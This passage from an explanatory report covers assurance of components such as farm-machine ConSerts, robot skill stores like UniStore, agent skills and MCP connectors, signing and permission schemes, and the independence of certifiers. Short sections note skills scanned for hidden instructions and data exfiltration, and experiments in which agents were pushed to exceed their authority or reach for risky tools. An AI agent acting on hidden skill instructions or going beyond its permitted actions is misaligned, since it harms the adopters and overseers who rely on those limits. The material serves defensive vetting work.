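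ConSerts would cover such changes, but there is little evidence that commercial machines use them. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, which describes the institute's current services, lists tools, software libraries and protocols but names no product that uses them. Demand may grow as machines become driverless. AEF's *What's new?* reports that AgXeed, which makes field robots, joined AEF with an interest in extending TIM to autonomous machines. The default level in the baler example relies on a driver to steer and to move off, so a robot would need a different default, such as stopping and waiting for help.

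### Shared definitions and false declarations

Like component contracts, ConSerts work only if the manufacturers use the same definitions. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide for engineers, divides the comparison into two steps. At composition time, the software checks whether the machines' certificates are compatible in principle. At evaluation time, which lasts as long as the machines work together, it checks which guarantees currently hold.

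When machines connect, their certificates match only if the service has the same type in both and any numerical ranges fit. If one manufacturer calls a property "latency" and another calls it "delay", the software finds no match, even if the numbers fit. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define the terms for each industry. That seems feasible for tractors, which already have AEF, but harder for a delivery robot that must work with lifts, doors and hospital equipment. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than ten years of work with ConSerts, calls the need for common formats and protocols a significant obstacle.

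Common definitions don't prevent false declarations. A digital signature can show who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. If a supplier overstates its scanner's accuracy, S will be true in the baler's function and the baler will follow the scanner's guidance off the swath. AEF makes manufacturers declare that the information they provide is true and complete. ConSerts are only as reliable as the certifier's check of the evidence. A certificate that was true when issued can also mislead if the scanner has since developed a fault that its own checks don't detect.

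### Uncertain evidence

Sensors are noisy, but a Boolean function accepts only true or false, so Fraunhofer IESE's software takes a majority vote over recent readings. With a window of three readings, a single wrong one has no effect, but a real change takes effect only at the second reading that shows it. If the software takes two readings a second, a tractor moving at 3 m/s travels another 1.5 m between the first and second of these readings.

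Small error rates also add up when a guarantee depends on many conditions, as they do when a system combines many probabilistic component contracts, but the function would still output only "true". Schneider, Reich and colleagues suggest that future versions could calculate with probabilities.

A different kind of certificate already does this for robots whose modules separate and recombine. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) presents a method that predicts whether each new arrangement can do a given job and certifies it only if the prediction is certain enough. Of 1,050 test episodes, 0.95 per cent included an unsafe decision, below the preset limit of 10 per cent. In the hard cases, the method certified 95.3 per cent of the arrangements that could do the job and 0.21 per cent of those that couldn't. A yes-or-no rule that rejected every arrangement with a detected fault rejected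 many that could still do the job. Boolean certificates can be overcautious in the same way, unless their authors define a separate level for each kind of fault.

### Trusting the program that does the checking

The program that evaluates the certificate is itself critical to safety, so it should ideally be small. *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) describes practical experience with ConSerts on microcontrollers, on nearby computers and in the cloud. Schmidt and colleagues also developed a tool that generates the program from the certificate, and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the generated code has about 150 fixed lines plus about 10 for each element of the certificate. A certificate with 20 elements would need about 350 lines, few enough for a person to review. The institute tested performance on a 64 MHz processor with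 256 kB of memory, comparable to the chips in safety-critical products. However, it had no validated compiler to turn the reviewed code into the program that runs.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors backed by stronger evidence. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the researchers proved that the generated C code correctly implemented the monitors' specification. They relied on randomised tests to show that the monitors wouldn't crash, and on tests and measurements to show that they wouldn't use too much time or memory.

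### Interactions that nobody listed

Even a perfect monitor checks only the conditions someone wrote down. Schneider, Reich and colleagues describe ConSerts as dividing an unknown environment into a series of foreseen variants, so no condition covers an unforeseen interaction.

Rushby gives an example from a single aircraft, an Airbus A340 flying over Europe in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel transfer was calculating the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. The backup systems didn't start because they were meant for a failure of both fuel computers, and the computers didn't report one. Rushby suggests monitoring the result, for example by checking that the fuel pumps run at least once an hour. Monitoring the computers' detailed requirements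 wouldn't have helped, because the requirements themselves were wrong. For the tractor and baler, a similar check would measure whether the tractor is standing still before the baler ejects a bale, regardless of what the tractor has guaranteed.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) takes this approach with a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. A separate, formally verified safety function stops the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle, even if the rest of its software is unverified. The researchers evaluated this one requirement and acknowledge that the lack of guarantees for the complete system limits their safety claims.

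### Certificates for learned components

A learned component makes the certificate harder to issue. If the swath scanner uses a neural network, the certifier needs evidence that the network will locate the swath whenever the stated conditions hold. Schneider, Reich and colleagues conclude that no current method provides strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended. They recommend relying on other parts of the system for safety, such as a simple supervisor that engineers can verify by conventional means.

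The network could still contribute runtime evidence. Software can estimate how likely the network's current output is to be wrong, using conditions such as fog or how much the input differs from the training data. The baler could drop to a lower level whenever the estimate is too high. In practice the estimate is often so high that the baler would drop too often, although combining estimates from several moments can help. A manufacturer could instead let the network guide the tractor along the swath and use a conventional sensor to stop the tractor when someone is in the way. A network error might then spoil a bale, but the protection of bystanders wouldn't depend on the network.

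## Brokers, registries and skill stores

Adopters often find components through a broker, such as a public registry, an app store or an industry database. A broker can list components, match them to requests, vet them, and stay answerable after delivery by warning adopters about defects and withdrawing bad items. AEF's database of farm machinery lists products, helps farmers match them, and relies on laboratories to vet them. If a broker accepts whatever suppliers submit, a listing shows only that somebody submitted the component.

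### From service registries to ASSERT4SOA

In the 2000s, companies began to build applications from services, which are programs that another organisation runs and that an application calls over a network. A supplier published a description of its service in a registry, which developers searched to find services and connect to them. The description covered how to call the service, such as its address and message format, but usually gave developers no independent evidence on matters such as whether the supplier kept customers' data confidential.

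Certifiers had tested software since the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense published the criteria known as the Orange Book. But an application built from services could use different services each time it ran, so the combination a certifier tested might not be the one that ran later. Anisetti and colleagues explain that certifying such applications required monitoring and repeated verification during operation.

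The research project ASSERT4SOA, dated to 2012, used machine-readable certificates for services so that users could choose and combine services by their certified properties. Related schemes infer an application's properties from those of its services, and check them again whenever one service replaces another.

### One request from query to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital's software agent sorts referral letters, some of them in Polish. The agent needs a translation service that will keep the letters confidential, because they contain patients' medical details. An ASSERT4SOA-style broker would handle the request in five steps.

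1. **Query.** The hospital asks for translation from Polish to English, and the broker returns 40 services. Listing fails here if the best service is missing, or if its supplier described it as "localisation" and the search doesn't recognise the word.
2. **Filter.** The hospital accepts only services with a certificate for confidentiality, which leaves six. This step is only as good as the vetting behind the certificates. A laboratory may have checked that the supplier encrypts stored letters but not whether its staff can read them.
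3. **Selection.** The broker ranks the six by price and accuracy. Matching fails if the accuracy scores come from news articles, because a service that translates news well may still confuse drug names.
4. **Delivery.** The hospital connects to the chosen service. If the supplier has released a new version since the laboratory's tests, the hospital receives something that nobody vetted.
5. **Withdrawal.** Six months later, an engineer discovers that the service keeps copies of the letters. The broker removes the listing, which protects future customers, but the hospital keeps sending letters until someone warns it or its software notices that the certificate is no longer valid.

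The last step requires the broker to know who is using the service. In aviation, the FAA's circular on reusable software already requires suppliers to keep a list of users and send them reports of problems. The proposed registry for Digital Dependability Identities would give machine makers similar warnings.

Even if every step works, the hospital's certificate covers confidentiality but not translation quality. Certifying the translation is harder because the service probably uses a learned model. Anisetti and colleagues point out that the older schemes define what they certify as a list of components with clear, deterministic behaviour, and a learned model doesn't fit that definition.

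### UniStore and other stores for robot skills

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, announced a public test of an app store for its humanoid robots on December 13, 2025, and formally opened the store as UniStore on May 7, 2026. The store's products, called actions, are predefined sequences of motion and logic that the owner installs and starts from a phone, according to *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, an account by the reseller RoboStore.

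The test version had three actions: a set of playful movements, a dance, and a martial arts routine modelled on Bruce Lee. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing* (Liao, 2025) reports that the martial arts routine was built partly from motion-capture data and works on two versions of the G1 robot. By the formal opening, there were 24 actions, according to PulseAugur's automated news digest *Unitree launches UniStore, the first app store for humanoid robot motion packages*. Dancing and boxing were still prominent, but eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) also lists work movements among the models that users can share.

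UniStore users can upload their own trained models and download other people's. They can also upload datasets, which other developers may use for training. A faulty dataset could do wider damage than a faulty action, because its faults could end up in models that people obtain elsewhere without hearing of UniStore.

Little is publicly known about what Unitree checks. Listings show the supported robots, the version and the developer. RoboStore's summary of the developer manual covers how to package, upload and update an action but mentions no safety review. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) quotes vendors as promising that "every skill is scanned, tested, and verified", but doesn't identify the vendors or describe the tests.

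The survey by Jena and colleagues identifies several gaps in the market for robot skills. One is provenance, meaning who made a skill, from what data, and how they tested it. Developers have no accepted standard for signing a skill or auditing its origin. Jena and colleagues propose measuring what share of the skills in a store come with a verifiable origin, a statement of the training data and a test record that others can reproduce. They estimate that today's share is far below their target, but they did not measure it.

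Another gap is the transfer of skills between robots with different bodies. According to the survey, UniStore advertises one skill for two humanoid robots, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged ones, the B2 and Go2. But CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reports that the store's website listed only the G1 as compatible and specified a minimum system version. The restriction is sensible. If a boxing routine extends a 60 cm arm to 10 cm short of a spectator, the same joint movements on a robot with a 72 cm arm would hit the spectator, with the fist moving 20 per cent faster.

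Combining skills is also difficult. An owner who downloads "make coffee" and "clear the table" might expect to run one after the other. If the first ends with a cup in the robot's hand and the second requires an empty hand, the robot may drop the cup. Component contracts could expose the conflict only if both developers had written down, in the same vocabulary, what each skill requires at the start and guarantees at the end. Jena and colleagues found that current motion packages are opaque and do not combine.

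The most serious gap is in safety. According to the survey, every skill on sale was static playback, meaning the robot repeats a fixed routine without checking whether the surroundings suit it. This makes some vetting easy, because a store can run the routine on the right robot and measure the space it needs. The store could then list "three metres of clear floor" as an assumption of use. But it can't check the owner's living room, and the robot won't detect a child walking into the space.

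Skills that respond to their surroundings would reduce this problem but make vetting harder. When a skill is a program whose effects depend on the scene, no general procedure can decide in advance whether it is safe in every scene. Jena and colleagues suggest that developers declare the conditions a skill needs, that skill stores screen it in simulation, and that monitors limit what the robot does in unfamiliar situations.

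The survey based its account of the market on one company's store, and the market is changing quickly. AgiBot, another Chinese company, introduced a similar platform called Link Craft in October 2025. On November 30, 2026, LimX Dynamics launched a store where users can obtain, upload and call skills. 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the company's founder asking a robot on stage to pass him some water, which it couldn't do until he added a grasping skill through the store. Picking up a bottle normally requires more than replaying a fixed movement, so this may be a step beyond the skills in the survey. A single demonstration doesn't show how often the robot would succeed with a different bottle or on a cluttered table.

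Vetting will matter more as the products become more ambitious, because checks that are strict enough for dances may be far too lax for nursing. OpenMind, which has its own robot app store, expects thousands of apps, and its founder Jan Liphardt told Robotics and Automation News (2026) that some would be for nursing and home safety.

### Skills and connectors for software agents

A skill for a software agent is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open specification, so different companies' agents can usually read the same skill. Many connectors to outside services follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools, data and prompts to an agent. The hospital might install a skill for handling referral letters and a connector to the translation service. Vetting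 the skill does not cover the connector or the service behind it.

A person first chooses which skills to install, and the agent then chooses among them for each task. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026), the agent initially sees only each skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. It reads the full instructions only if the description seems to fit the task. The agent can match "drafts release notes from the changes between two versions" to a real request more easily than "handles releases", which gives it almost no information about what the skill does.

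A directory can list a good skill that an agent never uses because the skill's description is poor. The agent carries on without the skill, and no error appears. If the description is too broad, the agent may use the skill for work it wasn't designed for.

Testing a skill also differs from testing ordinary software because a model has to interpret the instructions, and the same model may follow them differently on different runs. Destefanis recommends judging a skill by its pass rate over several runs. That rate applies only to the model and skill tested, so an adopter that uses another model has to repeat the test. Scripts inside the skill are ordinary code and can be tested as usual.

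### What directories check and what researchers find

ClawHub, a directory of agent skills, publishes more about its checks than UniStore does. Its security page for one listing, *Humanoid Robot Tracker*, covers malware and the risks of an agent following the skill's instructions. The page includes a scan by NVIDIA's SkillSpector tool for hidden instructions, attempts to send data elsewhere, excessive permissions, and problems in the skill's supply chain.

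The review found no executable code or hidden behaviour in this skill and called it reasonable to install for tracking robotics news. The most important warning, which follows that verdict, is about payments. The skill can make paid calls through a gateway that has only a numerical address, without a recognisable, encrypted domain, so ClawHub advises users to verify the publisher and the payment destination first.

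| | UniStore | ClawHub, for this listing |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A packaged robot motion | Instructions for a software agent |
| Information for the adopter | Supported robots, version and developer | Findings on malware and risky agent behaviour |
| Published review procedure | None in RoboStore's summary of the developer manual | A scan for named kinds of vulnerability |
| Work left to the adopter | Checking that the surroundings suit the motion | Verifying the publisher and where payments go |

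Neither operator's published material amounts to certification. Some badges in app stores and on websites have even misled buyers, which the next section covers.

*Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) cites an analysis by Ling and colleagues of 40,285 publicly listed skills for Anthropic's Claude. They found a good deal of redundancy, a concentration on software engineering, and safety risks, including skills that could change data or act on the underlying computer system. Some skills need this ability, such as one for deleting old files, but it makes mistakes more harmful.

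Liu also measured how well agents work with public skills. He rewrote eight of them with explicit sections on matters such as permissions, required evidence and the points where a person must approve an action. Six language models then each attempted 48 invented tasks twice with each version, producing 1,152 outputs. Some tasks lacked necessary information or pushed the agent to exceed its authority. The critical error rate was 8.3 per cent with the original skills and 1.3 per cent with the rewritten ones.

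The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. The rewritten skills may have worked better because they contained more information, regardless of how Liu organised it. In a separate experiment with his own skills, he controlled for this by comparing the structured version with a plain one of similar content, and the two scored almost the same. Language models did the scoring in both experiments, and in the one with public skills, the two scoring models had also produced some of the outputs. Eight skills are also too few to represent a directory of tens of thousands.

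Even good vetting leaves some risk for an adopter that installs many skills. Suppose 5 per cent of the skills submitted to a directory are harmful, and its review catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, 5 harmful and 931 harmless skills get through, so about 0.5 per cent of the listed skills are harmful. An adopter that picks 20 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of installing at least one harmful skill, which could compromise the agent's email and files if every skill has access to them.

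### Checking that the delivered item is the reviewed one

A review is useful only if the adopter receives the same item that was reviewed. The usual way to check this starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The supplier or reviewer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

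Like the certificates that machines exchange when they connect, a signature proves where a skill came from and that it has not been altered, but not that it is safe. A careless or dishonest supplier can sign a dangerous skill. The adopter also needs the reviewer's signature on the same fingerprint, because the supplier's signature alone does not show that the skill is the version that was reviewed.

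Other records answer different questions:

| Record | What the adopter can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who signed the files, and whether anyone has changed them | Whether the component is safe or works well |
| Version number | Which release this is | Whether two releases with the same number are identical, unless the signature covers both number and content |
| Declared permissions | Which files, services and actions the component should need | Whether it stays within them, unless other software enforces the limits |
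| Component inventory | Which libraries, models and other parts it contains | Whether the list is complete, and whether the parts are sound |
| Revocation notice | That the issuer has withdrawn its approval | Defects that nobody has reported yet |

An inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If a library used to read scanned letters has a serious flaw, the hospital can search its inventories for that library instead of examining every skill. The inventory should record exact versions. If a skill fetches the newest version of a library each time it runs, the signature on the skill doesn't cover the library, and the hospital could run code no reviewer has seen.

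Remote services are harder to record. The supplier can name the model behind its translation service in an inventory, but the hospital can't calculate the fingerprint of a model on someone else's computer. Even if the connector is signed, the supplier can change the model behind it after approval, a problem covered later with updates.

Declared permissions need enforcement because an agent may not follow written instructions. Liu tested this with simulated tools, some of which could make high-risk changes. In 192 trials across eight models, skills usually reduced attempts to use the risky tools, but the effect varied by model. He concludes that a skill can include a rule that discounts need a manager's approval, but the software controlling the discount tool must block any discount without that approval.

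### A trust scheme for skills

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) combines signatures, versions and enforced permissions in one scheme. Metere works for Enclawed, and the scheme draws on an open-source program also called Enclawed. The scheme treats a skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature and comes from a familiar registry.

Each skill comes with a signed manifest, a short structured file with five required fields. For a skill that translates the hospital's referral letters, they might be:

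| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Classification | Patient data, for clinical staff only |
| Capabilities | Read the referral letters, contact the translator's server, save drafts that can be undone |
| Signer | The hospital's security team |
| Version | 7 |
| Verification level | Declared |

The program that runs the agent, called the runtime, checks the manifest before the agent reads anything from outside:

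1. It confirms that the manifest has all the required fields and no unknown ones.
2. It looks up the signer in a list of trusted signers.
3. It checks the signature against both the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. It confirms that the signer may approve skills with this classification.
5. It confirms that the person running the agent may use them.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
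7. It passes the list of capabilities to a gate, the part of the runtime that controls the agent's actions.

A skill loads only if it passes every check. After that, the agent can rewrite it only by going through the gate, and a rewritten skill must be verified again before the next session.

A skill's verification level determines how often a person must approve its actions. For an unverified skill, a person must approve every action the runtime can't undo by itself. The runtime can discard a new draft it holds in memory, for example, but it can't recall an email or a payment. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within the listed capabilities, so the gate approves listed actions automatically. A "tested" skill has also passed trials designed to make it misbehave. The highest level, "formal", requires a machine-checked proof,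 which Metere calls aspirational.

The levels exist because people who must approve every request soon stop reading them. Requiring fewer approvals is sensible, but the declared level does so based on one signer's examination. If the hospital's skill also listed permission to email translated letters to patients, the agent could send them without asking anyone. An adopter could reasonably require the tested level for any skill that can send messages or spend money.

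The scheme is also inconsistent about actions missing from the manifest. Metere first writes that the gate denies them regardless of the skill's instructions, but the later rules for declared skills allow a person to approve them. Denial is safer, because otherwise a tired employee could grant a permission that the reviewer never considered.

Metere proposes deciding whether a skill deserves a higher level by comparing its observable effects with the runtime's log. Every effect must match an action that the log records as approved and carried out, and every such record must match a real effect. The translation skill would fail if it contacted a second server without a log entry, or if the log recorded a saved draft that didn't exist.

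This test can show that a skill stayed within its permissions, but not that it performed its task well. Suppose the skill translates a dose of 15 mg as 50 mg. It would still pass, because the signature is valid, the skill contacted only the permitted server, and the log matches what happened. The hospital would still need to test the translations or have someone check the doses against the original letters.

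Withdrawal is the least developed part of the scheme. The runtime rejects an old version of a skill if it has already encountered a newer one, which prevents an attacker from reintroducing a flaw that the supplier has fixed. But a newly installed runtime has no such history, so it would accept the old version. The set of loaded skills also stays fixed until the agent restarts, so if the hospital learned that a skill was leaking letters, it would have to end the session to remove it. Metere also assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, so the scheme does not protect against a thief who signs harmful skills in the hospital's name.

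An adopter can cover part of this gap by checking the broker's current revocation list before each session and at intervals during long ones. It must also decide what the agent should do when the list is unreachable. If the agent stops using the skill, the hospital's work depends on the broker's server, but if it continues, an attacker can keep a withdrawn skill in use by blocking the connection. For the translation skill, the hospital could stop sending letters outside and have staff translate the urgent ones until the connection returns.

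## Who employs the checker and how far the verdict can be trusted

A conformance certificate for a tractor and a signature on an agent's skill are both only as reliable as the judgement of whoever examined the evidence. An engineer employed by the supplier can read every training record but may be under pressure to approve a launch. An outside inspector feels less of that pressure but usually sees less of the evidence.

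### Five possible checkers

| Checker | Access to evidence | Expertise | Who pays | Liability for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everything about the component, little about the adopter's system | Knows the component best | The supplier | Can owe damages to the adopter and to injured people |
| Adopter | The whole system, plus whatever the supplier discloses | Knows the use, but may lack machine-learning specialists | The adopter | Bears its own losses and answers to people its system injures |
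| Platform owner | Its own platform, plus the documents its partners submit | Strong on whether a part fits the platform | The platform owner, its partners or both | Depends largely on the platform's terms |
| Independent certifier | What its client provides | Experience across many clients | Usually the company that wants the certificate | Often limited by contract, with insurance or reserves behind it |
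| State authority | Can often demand evidence by law | Often short of specialists | Taxpayers, and sometimes applicants through fees | Often little or none |

A certifier's liability varies a good deal between countries. A French appeal court held in 2021 that the certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work for the maker of PIP breast implants, which contained industrial silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had dismissed a patient's claim against the same certifier in 2017. Governments are even harder to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that accident victims could not recover damages from the government for the way the FAA had carried out its spot checks on aircraft designs.

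### Accreditation, or checking the checkers

An adopter can't easily tell a good certifier from a bad one, so accreditation bodies examine the certifiers. The two most relevant international standards are ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, which examine an item and report whether it meets stated requirements.

ISO/IEC 17065 is strict about certifiers' independence. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024), an accreditation body's checklist, has assessors check whether the certifier or any other part of the same company designs, makes, installs, distributes or maintains the product. They also check whether the certifier sells consultancy to its clients or hints that certification would be quicker with a particular consultant. The certifier needs insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. Its clients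 must tell it without delay about changes that could affect whether they still meet the requirements, which for a learned component would include many retrainings. The standard is being revised, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments on the final draft until October 28.

Inspection bodies have more freedom. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorted them into types A, B and C. The 2026 edition keeps type A and merges B and C into "non-A", as European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* explains, and inspection bodies have three years to switch. According to the *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, a type A body can't design, make, supply, buy, use or maintain the items it inspects or competing ones, or belong to a company that does. A non-A body can belong to such a company if the company separates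 inspection from its other work. Normally, no individual may both design an item and inspect it. A buyer who reads only "accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" therefore doesn't know whether the inspector's employer also sells the product.

Neither standard stops the inspected company from choosing and paying the checker. NATA says inspectors' pay must not influence their results, and PJLA asks whether certifiers publish how they are funded and general information about their fees. Accreditors don't repeat the inspections. They can confirm that a laboratory consistently follows its procedure for assessing a pedestrian detector, even if that procedure is weak.

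### NVIDIA's Halos laboratory

NVIDIA sells computers and software for cars and robots, and its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks other companies' products that must work with them, including sensors and the systems that carmakers build around NVIDIA's hardware and driving software. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the lab first gives the product's maker detailed checklists. It then holds a series of audits, each ending with a list of unresolved points, and issues a report and a certificate. A "Halos Certified" product has passed a review of its design and supporting documents. Certification of the final product by an outside agency is a separate assessment.

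ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), from the US accreditor, covers eleven kinds of inspection, ranging from functional safety and cybersecurity to autonomous farm machinery. Its scope document was last updated in June 2025, and the certificate expires on January 2, 2027. Inspectors review documentation in every case. In nine of the eleven, they compare the product with NVIDIA's own manuals and requirements, which draw on outside standards such as ISO 26262. In the other two, they use outside documents directly. One applies ISO/PAS 8800 and a related technical report to AI in safety-related functions, and the other applies United Nations vehicle regulations.

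ANAB classifies NVIDIA's laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body", but NVIDIA describes the laboratory's work as "independent inspection". ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), an announcement from ANAB's parent organisation, refers to "independent assurance". Although ANAB is independent of NVIDIA, the laboratory is not, and NVIDIA benefits commercially when more certified sensors work with its platform.

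The inspections still have some value, because a platform owner is probably the best-placed party to check its own assumptions of use. If NVIDIA's software needs a camera to report a fault within a certain time, its engineers know the limit and can check the camera's design documents against it. But the inspection is much weaker evidence that NVIDIA chose the right limit, or that the platform itself is safe. A review of documents also can't replace the thousands of trials needed to establish how often a detector misses a pedestrian.

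### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees examined designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. They had specialist knowledge and full access to the evidence, which the FAA's own staff could not have matched. On the 737 MAX, the delegated work included the flight-control software MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. In each of the two fatal crashes, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS.

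Several official inquiries examined what had gone wrong:

- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing delegated work.
- The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing without sending the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. FAA flight-test staff knew, but key FAA certification engineers said they did not.
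- The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, and none of them reported it to the agency.

The committee concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. But in January 2020 an advisory committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation had judged delegation effective and worth keeping with improvements. Congress also kept delegation, and in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and which decisions it may delegate.

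The inquiries revealed problems with access to information as well as with incentives. People inside the company had crucial information that didn't reach the officials who needed it. The company also changed MCAS after much of the early assessment, just as a supplier might retrain a model after a certifier has examined it. An adopter that relies on a supplier's internal reviewers should therefore ask who can report a problem outside the company without permission, and who must be told about late changes.

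### Changing how auditors are chosen and paid

Inquiries can identify a conflict of interest but can't measure its effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that could. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. A plant couldn't use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

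The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
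4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

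Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered, not just the choice of more honest auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

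Random rechecks should carry over best to AI components. A second laboratory can run the same model on the same held-back recordings and compare the error rates, which is easier than returning to a chimney. If rechecks cover 20 per cent of readings, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Rechecks work less well for an assurance case than for a measurement, because two honest experts may disagree about whether the argument is convincing, and paying them to agree could discourage the more careful one from objecting.

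Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI components. Gujarat had hundreds of fairly similar plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms, but few laboratories can assess a driving model, and one that understands cameras may know little about translation. Plants in Gujarat also had no reason to clean up unless they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, and it punished the worst polluters hardest. Honest reports about AI components would have less effect if no adopter or regulator would reject a bad component.

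### Websites with a trust seal

Even an honest checker can mislead buyers if its requirements are too easy to meet. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. He compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that used automated programs to visit sites. These programs gave each site its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

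| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is useful to a buyer only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He attributes it to adverse selection, since dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006.

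TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that about 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a check can improve every applicant and still leave the group worse than average if the applicants started out much worse. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things, such as junk mail, that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. Edelman acknowledges the mismatch but argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

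BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and its members did better, although three bad sites are too few to support a firm conclusion. Its reviews were slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Both organisations charged the sites they certified and disclaimed responsibility to the people who relied on the seals.

The result probably applies most directly to stores for skills and apps, where many buyers see only a badge. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that one store operator, Facebook, had sold app developers a "Verified App" badge but checked the security of their apps no more than that of other apps. A carmaker is less exposed, since its engineers can read the scope of a certificate and repeat some of the tests. Before relying on a badge, an adopter can ask how many applicants failed, how many certificates the issuer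 has withdrawn (TRUSTe had revoked two in ten years), and whether the issuer ran tests or only read answers to a questionnaire.

### Building an assurance profession

Unlike accountants and doctors, people who assess AI mostly have no examinations, codes of conduct or professional bodies that can expel them. The UK plans to change that. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

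The roadmap does not certify those firms because the ministry considers the market too young for general requirements on organisations' practices and skills, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). Accreditation by the national body, UKAS, faces a similar problem because there are still few technical standards for it to use, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. The ministry chose to start with the people who do the assessing, and in June 2026 it helped launch an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills each role requires, and map the information that assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*.

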